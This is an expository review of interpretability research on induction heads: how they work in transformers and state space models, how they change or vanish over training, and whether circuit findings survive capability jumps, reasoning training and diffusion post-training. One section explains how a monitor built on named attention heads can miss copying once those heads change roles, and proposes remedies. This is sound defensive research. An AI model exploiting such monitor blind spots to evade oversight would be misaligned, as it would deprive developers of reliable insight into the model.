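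In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of small two-layer models. Their main task gives a model a list of items and labels, such as A 2 C 3 F 9, and then repeats an item, such as C. The model should answer 3. To trace how the model finds the answer, the researchers replaced the first C with another item, which removes the information the model needs. They then restored the original internal vector at a single position between the two layers and checked whether the model gave the right answer again.

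In an ordinary induction circuit, the first layer writes "C came just before" at the position of the 3. Restoring that position should therefore repair the answer. If restoring the final C repairs it instead, the first layer has already found the label by itself. For the widest models, the probability of the correct answer was:

| Model | Original list | First C replaced | Restored at the 3 | Restored at the final C |
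|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 85% |

Based is a hybrid model that alternates a more efficient form of attention with short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it. It uses the same two steps as the transformer, but a convolution replaces the previous-token head. Mamba and DeltaNet, two other alternatives to ordinary attention, complete the task in one layer.

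Mamba seems to perform induction with the help of a short convolution, usually four tokens wide, which each layer applies before the state update. When the researchers narrowed the convolution to one token, so that it carried no information about earlier tokens, Mamba failed the task, but it succeeded with a width of two. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, the convolution moved information about an item to the position of the *next* item, where the model could store it together with the label in between. The state then carried the pair forward until the item appeared again.

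Arora and colleagues count this as induction because Mamba links an item to its label, then retrieves the label when the item appears again. By that definition, Mamba implements the same algorithm through a different mechanism. A stricter definition that requires attention to the label's position would exclude Mamba, which has no attention. Mamba's mechanism resembles that of the smeared-key models of Olsson and colleagues, which could also do induction in one layer.

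Mamba can also learn the two-layer version. In a harder task, an item and its label can be several tokens apart, as in "John decided to have chicken", so a narrow convolution may not span them. Mamba without convolutions still scored 93.4% on this task, and restoring the position of the label recovered most of its performance. Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine the circuit, because the same kind of model can solve two retrieval tasks in different ways.

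The evidence is much thinner for state-space models trained on natural language. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) finds that Mamba's states at matching positions in repeated text are very similar, and that Mamba needs more context than a transformer before induction emerges. But two states might be similar just because the model has read the same token at both positions, so the similarity is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Arora and colleagues worked only with small models and artificial data, so their results don't establish what happens in a large hybrid with both attention and state-space layers. Such a model could form ordinary induction heads, rely on convolutions, or do both.

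### Induction in a production model

The most detailed evidence from a model in public use comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave it a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Earlier tracing methods could show that the model copied the name from the first mention, but not why it attended to that mention.

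To explain the attention, they broke the residual stream into features, directions that tend to stand for a recognisable concept such as "first name". If feature $a$ has direction $v_a$ and strength $f_a(i)$ at position $i$, then apart from some leftover terms the attention score is

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; v_a^T W_Q^T W_K\, v_b .$$

Each term measures how much a pair of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position, contributes to the attention between the two positions. Sorting the terms by size gives a readable list of why the head attends to the earlier position.

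This circuit has the same two steps as the textbook one. Some heads first carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Later heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copy the name. But the later heads do more than match identical tokens. They also attend to names in general, and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Even the previous-token step depends on meaning, since its heads connect a first name to a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

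Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their effect on the attention of a chosen set of heads. The model stopped copying and suggested common aunt names instead. They had to intervene on about 3–10% of all heads, partly because later heads began attending to "Sally" when the others stopped. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many. On a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the model used two kinds of matching at once. "Mary" matched "the token after Mary", as in ordinary induction, and the feature for an aunt's name matched separately.

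So the algorithm is still recognisable, but it uses more heads and several kinds of matching in parallel. The method explains only the score between two positions, not how positions compete in the softmax, and the researchers set aside the effect of distance. They also chose the heads for their role in one prompt, so we cannot compare the 3–10% with Xu's count of induction heads.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at heads in the same model on a much broader range of text and found induction heads throughout its layers. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle match more loosely, for example between languages, between opposites or between the first items of two lists. One head seems to help with rhyme. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" and makes another line break more likely.

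The features show that the head's query-key circuit matches an "ee" sound instead of a particular token, but its output-value circuit copies the line break just as an ordinary induction head would. Olsson and colleagues suspected that fuzzy induction works like literal induction on more abstract vectors, and this head supports that idea. It also performs literal induction on other parts of the text, although a score that counts only exact repeats leaves out much of what it does.

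Luger and colleagues warn that a head's behaviour on a narrow test rarely matches its behaviour on ordinary text. Researchers had described one early head as measuring the width of a line, but it also connects the two halves of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words.

Both Anthropic studies examine selected heads and prompts in one 2024 model that is much weaker than today's leading models. Neither removes all the induction heads to measure how much in-context learning is lost, so the studies confirm that a production model uses induction but don't show how much the model depends on it.

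## What happens to the circuit after the phase change?

Most of a model's training comes after the phase change, and gradient descent keeps adjusting the induction heads along with the rest of the model. A list of induction heads that is correct when they form may therefore be wrong a trillion tokens later.

Yongzhong Xu tested this in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* on public snapshots of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, using about eight to ten per model. The three models were trained on 300 billion, 3 trillion and 5.1 trillion tokens, respectively. Xu tested every head in every snapshot, and a head passed if its induction selectivity was at least 50, as in Xu's other counts. Researchers often trace a finished model's induction heads back through training instead, which misses heads that did induction for a while and then stopped.

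### How many of the first induction heads remain?

Xu compared the first set of heads to pass the test, $E$, with the final set, $F$, using the Jaccard overlap:

$$J(E, F) = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E \cup F|} .$$

The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose heads 1, 2, 3 and 4 pass early in training and heads 3, 4, 5 and 6 pass at the end. Two heads are in both sets and six are in at least one, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Half of the original heads still pass at the end, but the overlap is lower than that because the six also include the heads that pass only at the end.

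The overlaps and head counts that Xu reports imply the following numbers:

| Model | Heads at formation | Heads at the end | In both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |

The overlaps are similar, but the models changed in different ways. OLMo 1B lost no induction heads and gained two. Pythia 1B and OLMoE each lost three of their first five. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1, while the selectivity of another head rose from 25 to 165.

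Some heads finished close to the threshold of 50. One of OLMo's new heads ended at 56, and one of Pythia's strongest early heads fell from 164 to around 50. But the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100, so the choice of 50 doesn't explain the turnover.

Kapl and colleagues found more continuity in their 3-billion-parameter model, which they grew by duplicating layers. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads that were already doing induction before the first duplication. This continuity is partly built in, because copying a layer also copies its induction heads. They also traced the final heads backwards, so they could have missed early induction heads that did not last.

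### Heads that become attention sinks

Many heads end up as attention sinks, which attend mostly to the start token. Attention weights always sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is useful. Xu's test sequences always contain a match, so a sink in this test is a head that attends mostly to the start token despite the match.

By the end of training, 58% of the heads in Pythia 1B, 76% in OLMoE and 81% in OLMo 1B were sinks. In OLMo 1B, the share jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring snapshots at 117 and 264 billion tokens. No sinks appeared in the first two layers of any model. Sinks formed first in the middle layers and only later, if at all, in the layers just above the first two.

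Sinks also persist, unlike induction heads. Using the same threshold of 50, Xu found that no head stopped being a sink once it became one, and that the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Sinks may persist because a head whose output hardly affects the loss gets little gradient to change it, but Xu didn't test this.

### Do the lost heads still matter?

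A head can stop attending like an induction head and still help the model do induction. To test for this, Xu removed the heads that had lost their induction pattern and measured the model's accuracy on the synthetic copying test. Some of these heads had become attention sinks, and others had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token that follows that copy.

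| Heads removed | What they became | Change at formation | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three early induction heads | Sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE: three early induction heads | One sink, two duplicate-token heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: head 2 of layer 10 | Sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: head 1 of layer 6 | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | Induction heads | −1.7 | −4.3 |

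The heads that became sinks no longer mattered; removing them had about the same effect as removing random heads from the same layers. But removing head 1 of layer 6 in OLMoE still reduced the finished model's accuracy on the test by well over half, even though the head's induction selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1.

Xu proposes that this head switched to an earlier step of the same circuit, finding the earlier copy of the token, which head 15 of layer 3 does throughout training. The order of the layers allows this, since three of OLMoE's four final induction heads come after layer 6 and could read the head's output. But Xu didn't trace what this head passes on either, so it could be helping in some other way.

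Both outcomes occur within OLMoE, so the difference between ordinary and mixture-of-experts models can't by itself explain them. But OLMoE is the only model where an induction head became a duplicate-token head. Xu also studied only one training run of each model, and another run might well lose different heads.

The finished models also get only 4–5% of the 2,000 test sequences right, so a drop of 3.1 points is about 60 sequences. Xu compared each result with only four to eight random removals, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. The snapshots are far apart as well. OLMoE's first was taken at 20 billion tokens, long after the phase change usually happens, so other induction heads could have formed and disappeared before it.

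### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had already seen heads swap roles in other circuits. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, they studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 154 snapshots of each model taken over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks: identifying an indirect object, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year.

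To find each circuit, they estimated how much corrupting each connection between components would change the answer. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance with all the others corrupted.

Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of training, and the heads needed for a task appeared at about the same time as the ability to do it. Induction heads, which help with two of the tasks, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. The models mostly kept their abilities, though the heads responsible sometimes changed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names into the answer at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", faded late in training just as a head in the last layer took over.

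Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm had changed too, using the indirect-object task. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". The circuit works in three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" into the answer, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

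For each step in the circuit, the researchers divided the effect of the heads they identified by the effect of all the heads that could contribute. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly steady after the circuit formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Because the researchers identified the heads again in each training snapshot, one name-mover head could replace another without lowering the share.

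This is good evidence that the main steps survive a change of heads. But a share of 50% means that unclassified heads produce half of a step's effect, and those heads could change what they do without changing the share. The models also differ in some details. Pythia-160M, unlike the larger models, has no duplicate-token heads in this circuit. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability on only one task, and they expect that results might differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

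*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed. The researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts with different answers and copied the outputs of a few heads from one prompt to the other. If this switched the model's answer on more than 90% of pairs, they counted those heads as sufficient to carry the answer.

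All ten finished models identified the indirect object with 91–99% accuracy, but the smallest set of heads found to be sufficient ranged from one to five. In the most closely followed run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from as high as 93% to 29%.

### Can in-context learning disappear?

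In all these cases the model keeps the ability. But small models can learn to use their context and then stop doing so, as Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained 12-layer models on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one more image to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, and the context always included other images of the character to be labelled. The model could therefore either copy the label from the context or memorise each character's label.

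To tell these strategies apart, Singh and colleagues tested the models on sequences where they had assigned new labels at random, so the models could predict the labels only from the context. Accuracy on this test rose and then slowly fell, while the training loss kept improving. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Earlier researchers had missed the decline in this setting because they stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy had peaked.

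Deeper models didn't keep the ability more reliably. The decline was slower when there were more characters to memorise and, up to a point, when some characters were much more common than others. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the decline altogether, which suggests that memorising needs larger weights than using the context does.

### Competing strategies that share a circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) explain this decline in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They reproduced it in a two-layer model without MLPs, using sequences with only two labelled images before the question. The model's final strategy still uses the context a little. If the model has learned that a character's label is 24, it looks for 24 among the labels in the context and copies it, whichever image it is paired with.

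Both strategies use almost the same second-layer heads. The first-layer heads initially attend to the previous token, as in the usual induction circuit. Later, they attend to the current token instead, and the second-layer heads attend to the memorised label.

To check this, the researchers combined the second layer of the finished model with the first layer from earlier snapshots. After the initial phase change, each hybrid behaved like the original model at the snapshot that supplied its first layer. When they instead froze the first layer at some point in training, the model's behaviour stopped changing. So the second-layer induction heads remain, but the model now uses them for something else.

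The strategies compete, but they also help each other. A model trained on sequences that could only be solved from context was stuck on a plateau for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a model that had finished switching to the memorised strategy. However, once a model had fully learned the memorised strategy by itself, training on the usual mixed data no longer produced in-context learning.

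They capture both effects in a toy loss with four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \bigl(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\bigr)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, which both strategies share. The vector $a$ stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, and $d$ for the first layer's role in the memorised strategy. Stars mark the vectors' ideal values. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of one vector is multiplied by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its vectors are right. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and each of the others has 20, which makes $d$ slower to learn.

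In-context learning therefore develops first. But even when it is perfect, the first bracket still equals $\mu$, so the model can lower its loss further by learning $d$. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, and $a$ eventually shrinks to zero.

The toy model also predicts that in-context learning, the faster strategy, should last if $\mu$ is zero, meaning that the context gives answers as good as memorisation does. To make the context more useful, the researchers included the exact query image among the examples, instead of other drawings of the same character. In-context learning then lasted, and it showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model either. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern in another artificial task, where the model replaces a solution that generalises with one that it learns slowly but that fits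 the training data better.

### Does this happen in language models?

Singh and colleagues didn't test language models in their 2023 study. They suggest that natural language delays the decline because it has a large vocabulary and many rare words. They warn that developers might not notice a gradual loss, and they are most concerned about small models trained for unusually long.

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) found a limited version of the effect in MultiBERTs, a set of language models that learn to fill in missing words. They trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the models' internal vectors. They then tested it on sentences of the form "The … is …" with random vectors in both gaps, where the position of each gap is enough to give the right answer. Accuracy on these sentences rose early in training and then fell to chance. Pythia-1.4B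 showed a similar decline.

For real words, the benefit of context faded much more slowly. The fading may not be a loss of ability, since a model that already knows "dog" is a noun has less to gain from context. The model could also be failing on random vectors because they look less and less like the word vectors it has learned to use. Since classifying words doesn't require copying, the experiment provides little evidence about induction heads.

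Copying may have declined similarly in Xu's results. Removing the early induction heads lowered accuracy by about 10 points when they formed, so Pythia 1B and OLMoE must have got at least 10% of the test right then, compared with 4–5% at the end of training. But at such low accuracy, removing a single random set of heads can change the result by several points, so the decline is only weak evidence that the induction heads themselves got worse.

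On ordinary text, there is little sign of the decline seen in the small models. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the token-loss difference stayed nearly constant after the phase change. Removing induction heads still hurt the prediction of later tokens in the models that Kapl and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, and it still worsened OLMoE's performance on web text after 5.1 trillion tokens of training.

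This difference makes sense. Labels in the artificial task never change, so the model can eventually memorise them all. But a language model keeps encountering new names, and familiar words that are followed by different words in different texts, so copying from context remains useful. It could still gradually stop using context in particular cases once it has memorised the answers.

### A monitor built on named heads

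A developer who wants to detect when OLMoE is copying from its prompt might find the five induction heads at 20 billion tokens and build a monitor that reads their attention. By the end of training, only two of them still do induction. Of the other three, one has become a sink and two attend to the wrong token for the monitor's purposes. Two new induction heads have also formed, which the monitor doesn't read. The monitor could miss copying because it reads the wrong heads.

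The obvious remedy is to find the heads again after each stretch of training. This takes fairly little compute, and the threshold doesn't seem to need adjusting. In five snapshots of Pythia 1B, the 99th percentile of selectivity for a random position stayed between 1.45 and 2.08. But the test would miss duplicate-token heads that still matter, so the developer should also remove the listed heads and measure how much copying remains.

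A short list of induction heads may leave out most of what lets a model predict repeated text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models, which eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of seeing a random sequence a second time. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 heads eliminated 97.1% of that benefit, but removing a comparison group that shared 222 of those heads eliminated 90.5%. The 443 heads account for nearly all of the benefit, but the group is too broad to show which heads the monitor should track.

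Testing on too few prompts can also make a false claim look true. He et al. examined claims that a smaller set of heads would be enough to carry an answer, all of which were false for the sets they had found. Estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported these claims 12% of the time, and 38% of the time when the true success rate was within two percentage points of the threshold.

The monitor should also cover the heads that feed the induction heads. In the two-layer model that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025, the second layer's weights changed little while the model switched strategies, so a check on those weights would have missed the switch. Testing what the heads attend to when labels change would have revealed it. Developers should repeat such tests after fine-tuning, since Tigges and colleagues followed their circuits only through the original training.

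## How far does the case carry over to other capability jumps?

Induction heads are one case of a sudden gain in ability, and probably an easy one. The circuit is small and simple, and it forms in the first few percent of training. Researchers analyzed it in two-layer models before they looked for it in large ones. It seems to add an ability without changing many others, and it became famous partly because people could understand it. Any of these features could have helped earlier findings survive, so we need to look at jumps that lack some of them.

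### The circuit that researchers noticed

Neel Nanda, who worked on the original induction-head paper, suggested in a 2023 interview on the AXRP podcast that most circuits may form in phase changes, and that induction heads were just important enough for people to notice. Nanda called this a toy hypothesis, since few people had checked how other circuits form. Barez and colleagues also think that most sudden changes are too small to show in the average loss.

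Researchers who notice a circuit still have to explain it. Nanda said that researchers understand attention heads much better than MLP neurons, partly because they can look at where a head attends. If ten circuits formed suddenly and researchers could explain only the two made up mainly of attention heads, the published cases would suggest that interpretability works well after sudden changes, even though it had failed on the other eight. Barez and colleagues see this bias across the field, where papers often report carefully selected examples, or abilities on which a method works well, and leave out the failures.

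One well-understood jump is enough to refute the claim that sudden gains *must* make earlier understanding obsolete, regardless of how researchers chose it. But a developer can't infer from a selected case how often understanding survives.

The simple description of induction stayed useful even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the heads also match on meaning and rhyme. This partly answers the worry that the circuit is too simple. But the task there was still copying, and there may be no equally short description of how a model plans.

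### The sudden acquisition of syntax

The closest parallel comes from BERT, an early Google language model that fills in masked words. Researchers had found attention heads in trained BERT models that connect grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", one head might attend from "nests" to "ugly" and another from "nests" to "builds". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from three random seeds to see when this syntactic attention appears.

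Researchers used the heads' attention to guess which word each word depends on grammatically, and scored the heads by how often the guess was right. This score rose sharply at the start of a steep drop in the loss, which ran from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. The score then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the models improved sharply on BLiMP, a test of grammar, only after that. The jumps also appeared under continuous scores, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them.

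To test whether the grammar depends on the attention, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss to

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij} .$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss on masked words, $D(i)$ contains the words that depend on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. BLiMP asks the model to prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing gives 50%. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

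| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. I think this is slightly too strong. The penalised model still scores 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the ordinary model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models eventually find other ways to represent some of what they lose. The penalty also discourages attention to the words that carry the grammatical information, which could hurt grammar whatever mechanism the model uses.

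BERT's syntax shares two weaknesses with the induction case as a test of whether understanding lasts. The change comes in the first 3% of a planned million steps, and researchers knew what the heads looked like before they studied how the heads form. But it adds evidence that strategies compete during training. The penalised models' loss dropped earlier, at around step 6,000, apparently because they learned a different strategy. A short penalty slightly improved the model, although the advantage faded with longer training. A long penalty stopped the usual structure from ever appearing properly. The mechanism researchers find can therefore depend on what happened early in training.

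The amount of syntactic attention also didn't predict how capable a model was when Chen and colleagues compared ordinary training runs with different seeds. A developer who measured it could tell roughly when a model learns grammar, but not how well it learns it.

Ablation could also make an outdated finding appear to hold. A structure might form early, lose its purpose, and remain so entangled with the rest of the model that removing it still does damage. Nanda expected such structures to exist but didn't know of an example.

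### Three circuits in succession

The induction circuit mostly seems to add something new, but *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which each new circuit replaces the last. A two-layer model receives four labelled items, then a fifth item to label. The labels follow one of three tasks, each pairing items with labels differently. The fifth item isn't among the four examples, so the model can't copy its label and has to infer which task applies.

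With one head per layer, training went through three stages:

| Accuracy | What the first layer attends to | What the second layer attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The item in question | The item in question |
| About 75% | The labels in the examples | The item in question |
| 100% | The item before each label, which joins the pair | The labels, now joined with their items |

At first the model ignores the examples and chooses among the labels it has memorised for the item. In the middle stage it uses the labels in the examples without knowing which items they belong to. To see why this helps, take a simpler version with two tasks and $K$ items, in which every item has its own label and the two tasks never agree on an item. The model has narrowed the answer down to two labels. If one of them appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be the other. With four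 examples, this happens with probability

$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{K-2}{4}}{\binom{K-1}{4}} = \frac{4}{K-1} ,$$

and the model guesses the rest of the time, so its accuracy is $(1+p)/2$. With 17 items, $p$ is 25% and accuracy is 62.5%. Models that Minegishi and colleagues restricted to this circuit closely matched the predicted accuracy.

A correct explanation of the first stage would have been wrong about one layer after the first jump and about both layers after the second. Knowing about induction would still have helped, because in the last stage the first layer combines each label with the item before it, much as a previous-token head does. Three simple attention scores are also enough to track all the changes, although Minegishi and colleagues designed them for the circuits they had already found.

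When the model had more heads, its accuracy rose smoothly while its circuits still changed abruptly. This fits Nanda's hypothesis, and it means developers can't wait for a visible jump in performance before checking whether their explanations still hold. The model is tiny, so we don't know how often this happens in language models. Grokking, in which a small network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data, also has a detailed mechanistic explanation, but Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that its quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining.

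### Finding the heads behind a jump

Researchers could look for induction heads in large models because they already had a definition of them. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tried a method that doesn't need such a definition. They applied it to Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size and tasks such as continuing a repeated list of digits, completing a pattern and identifying an indirect object.

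For each task, they found the first snapshot that gave the right answer and the one just before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier. They took one head's attention pattern from the later snapshot and imposed it on the same head in the earlier one, leaving everything else unchanged. They repeated this for every head, picked the 16 heads whose patterns most raised the probability of the right answer, and imposed all 16 patterns at once. This recovered most of the jump. Apparently, the earlier snapshot could already use the relevant information and mainly lacked the ability to find it.

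That is encouraging for earlier findings, since much of the mechanism must be the same before and after the jump. Sudden gains also do not always occur in one early window of training. Models of the same size learned the repetition task at very different points, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Every model with 160 or 410 million parameters eventually learned it, but some smaller ones never did.

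The method can be used only after the jump, and it tests only changes in attention, the part of a model that researchers understand best. If a jump depended on new computations in the MLPs, the imposed patterns would leave a gap in performance, so the failure would at least be visible. Baherwani and colleagues mostly used a single prompt per task, though they checked that their findings also hold with several. The heads they found for the repetition task include ones that attend to the previous token and ones that copy, which are parts of an already known circuit.

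### Gains from reasoning training

Large models also gain abilities after their original training, when developers train them to work through problems step by step. Developers can do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good solutions it writes itself, or distillation, which trains it to imitate another model's solutions. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether these methods create new mechanisms or make better use of old ones. They compared nine reasoning models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their base models.

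They first sorted the sentences in each model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its residual stream. Then they let the base model solve problems with the reasoning model running alongside. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's internal state determined which vector to add. The table gives the results on a set of 500 mathematics problems for two descendants of the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

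| Training method | Base model | Base model with vectors | Reasoning model | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Averaged over three benchmarks, the vectors recovered about 76% of the gain in the four models trained only with reinforcement learning and about 11% in the other five. Four of those five were trained by distillation and one by both methods. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, the researchers changed only about 5–12% of tokens. They tried random vectors in two of those pairs, and these made the base model worse.

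Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. If so, findings about a base model's mechanisms should largely survive reinforcement learning. But on the two harder benchmarks, the vectors recovered only about half the gain in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. The researchers also trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, so the vectors' success shows that a small intervention can make the base model reason this way, but not that the reasoning model uses the same circuits. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for distillation may partly reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

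One of the distilled models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, shows that old and new parts can mix. The vectors recovered essentially none of its gain, yet Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that distillation had reused a direction in the base model's residual stream. Adding this direction made the distilled model backtrack, meaning it abandoned a line of reasoning and tried another, but never had that effect on the base model.

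Someone who found this direction in the base model would have been right that it existed, but could not have learned from the base model's behaviour what the direction would later do. This failure differs from losing track of a head, because the old part is still there and has a new role. Ward and colleagues say they found only one component of the mechanism. The direction is active in most text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it.

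A more direct attempt to find new reasoning circuits gave confusing results. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared the circuits of models before and after reasoning training. About two thirds of the original heads stayed in the circuit after distillation, alongside many new ones. During reinforcement learning, new heads came and went as the reward rose and fell. They then removed 5 to 10 heads from two distilled models and tested them on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition:

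| Heads removed | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| New "reasoning" heads | 26.6% | 53.3% |
| Heads found only in the original model's circuit | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0% | 50.0% |

The fall from 30.0% to 26.6% amounts to one problem, although removing the same heads lowered the score by three problems on the following year's competition. In the larger model, removing any of the three groups improved the score. Park and colleagues think this is because some new heads interfere with the model's reasoning. It could equally mean that the method identified the wrong heads. The researchers found them by contrasting the openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model, so some of the heads may control how an answer starts rather than how the model solves the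 problem.

### Better answers through different connections

The hardest test of whether interpretability findings last comes from models that learned a new way to generate text. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides, rather than predicting one token after another. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2, with diffusion models that other developers had made from them.

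For each task, they estimated how much every connection between components affected the answer and kept the top 1,000 connections in each model. Their overlap scores imply roughly these numbers of shared connections:

| Task | Accuracy, Qwen2.5 pair | Shared | Accuracy, LLaMA-2 pair | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an indirect object | 96% → 90% | 324 | 97% → 88% | 162 |
| Name a later year | 96% → 92% | 450 | 94% → 83% | 102 |
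| Reach a target number by arithmetic | 24% → 48% | 16 | 25% → 32% | 62 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 63% → 75% | 367 | 64% → 70% | 35 |

On the arithmetic task, the first model's accuracy doubled while only 16 of the 1,000 most important connections stayed the same. Kong and colleagues used only problems that both models of a pair had solved, so the diffusion model handled even the old problems differently. The Qwen2.5 pair kept many connections when filling in phrases, so the number of shared connections doesn't neatly follow the type of task. Depth changed more consistently, with the important computation moving about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs on the last two tasks, which require the model to consider the whole answer at once.

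This is strong evidence that a gain in ability can come with a major reorganisation. But the developers changed the training objective, the data and the way the model writes all at once, so it isn't a clean example of a capability jump. It also doesn't show that the algorithm changed, because different connections can carry out the same steps, as they do when heads swap roles in ordinary training, and 1,000 connections are only part of each model's computation. Still, a list of the original model's important components would have been nearly useless for explaining how its successor does arithmetic.

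### What a harder test would look like

The induction phase change didn't rewrite earlier circuits, and I think this difference most weakens the case as a guide to other jumps. Minegishi and colleagues saw whole circuits replaced in a toy model, and Kong and colleagues saw most of the important connections change in real models. If such changes are common, the survival of earlier findings in the induction case may reflect that particular circuit more than sudden gains in general. The selection effect is the next most serious problem, because nobody has counted the jumps that researchers tried and failed to explain. Early timing matters less, since Baherwani and colleagues could trace jumps at many points in training. Knowing the circuit in advance is still a serious advantage, as the trouble with reasoning heads suggests.

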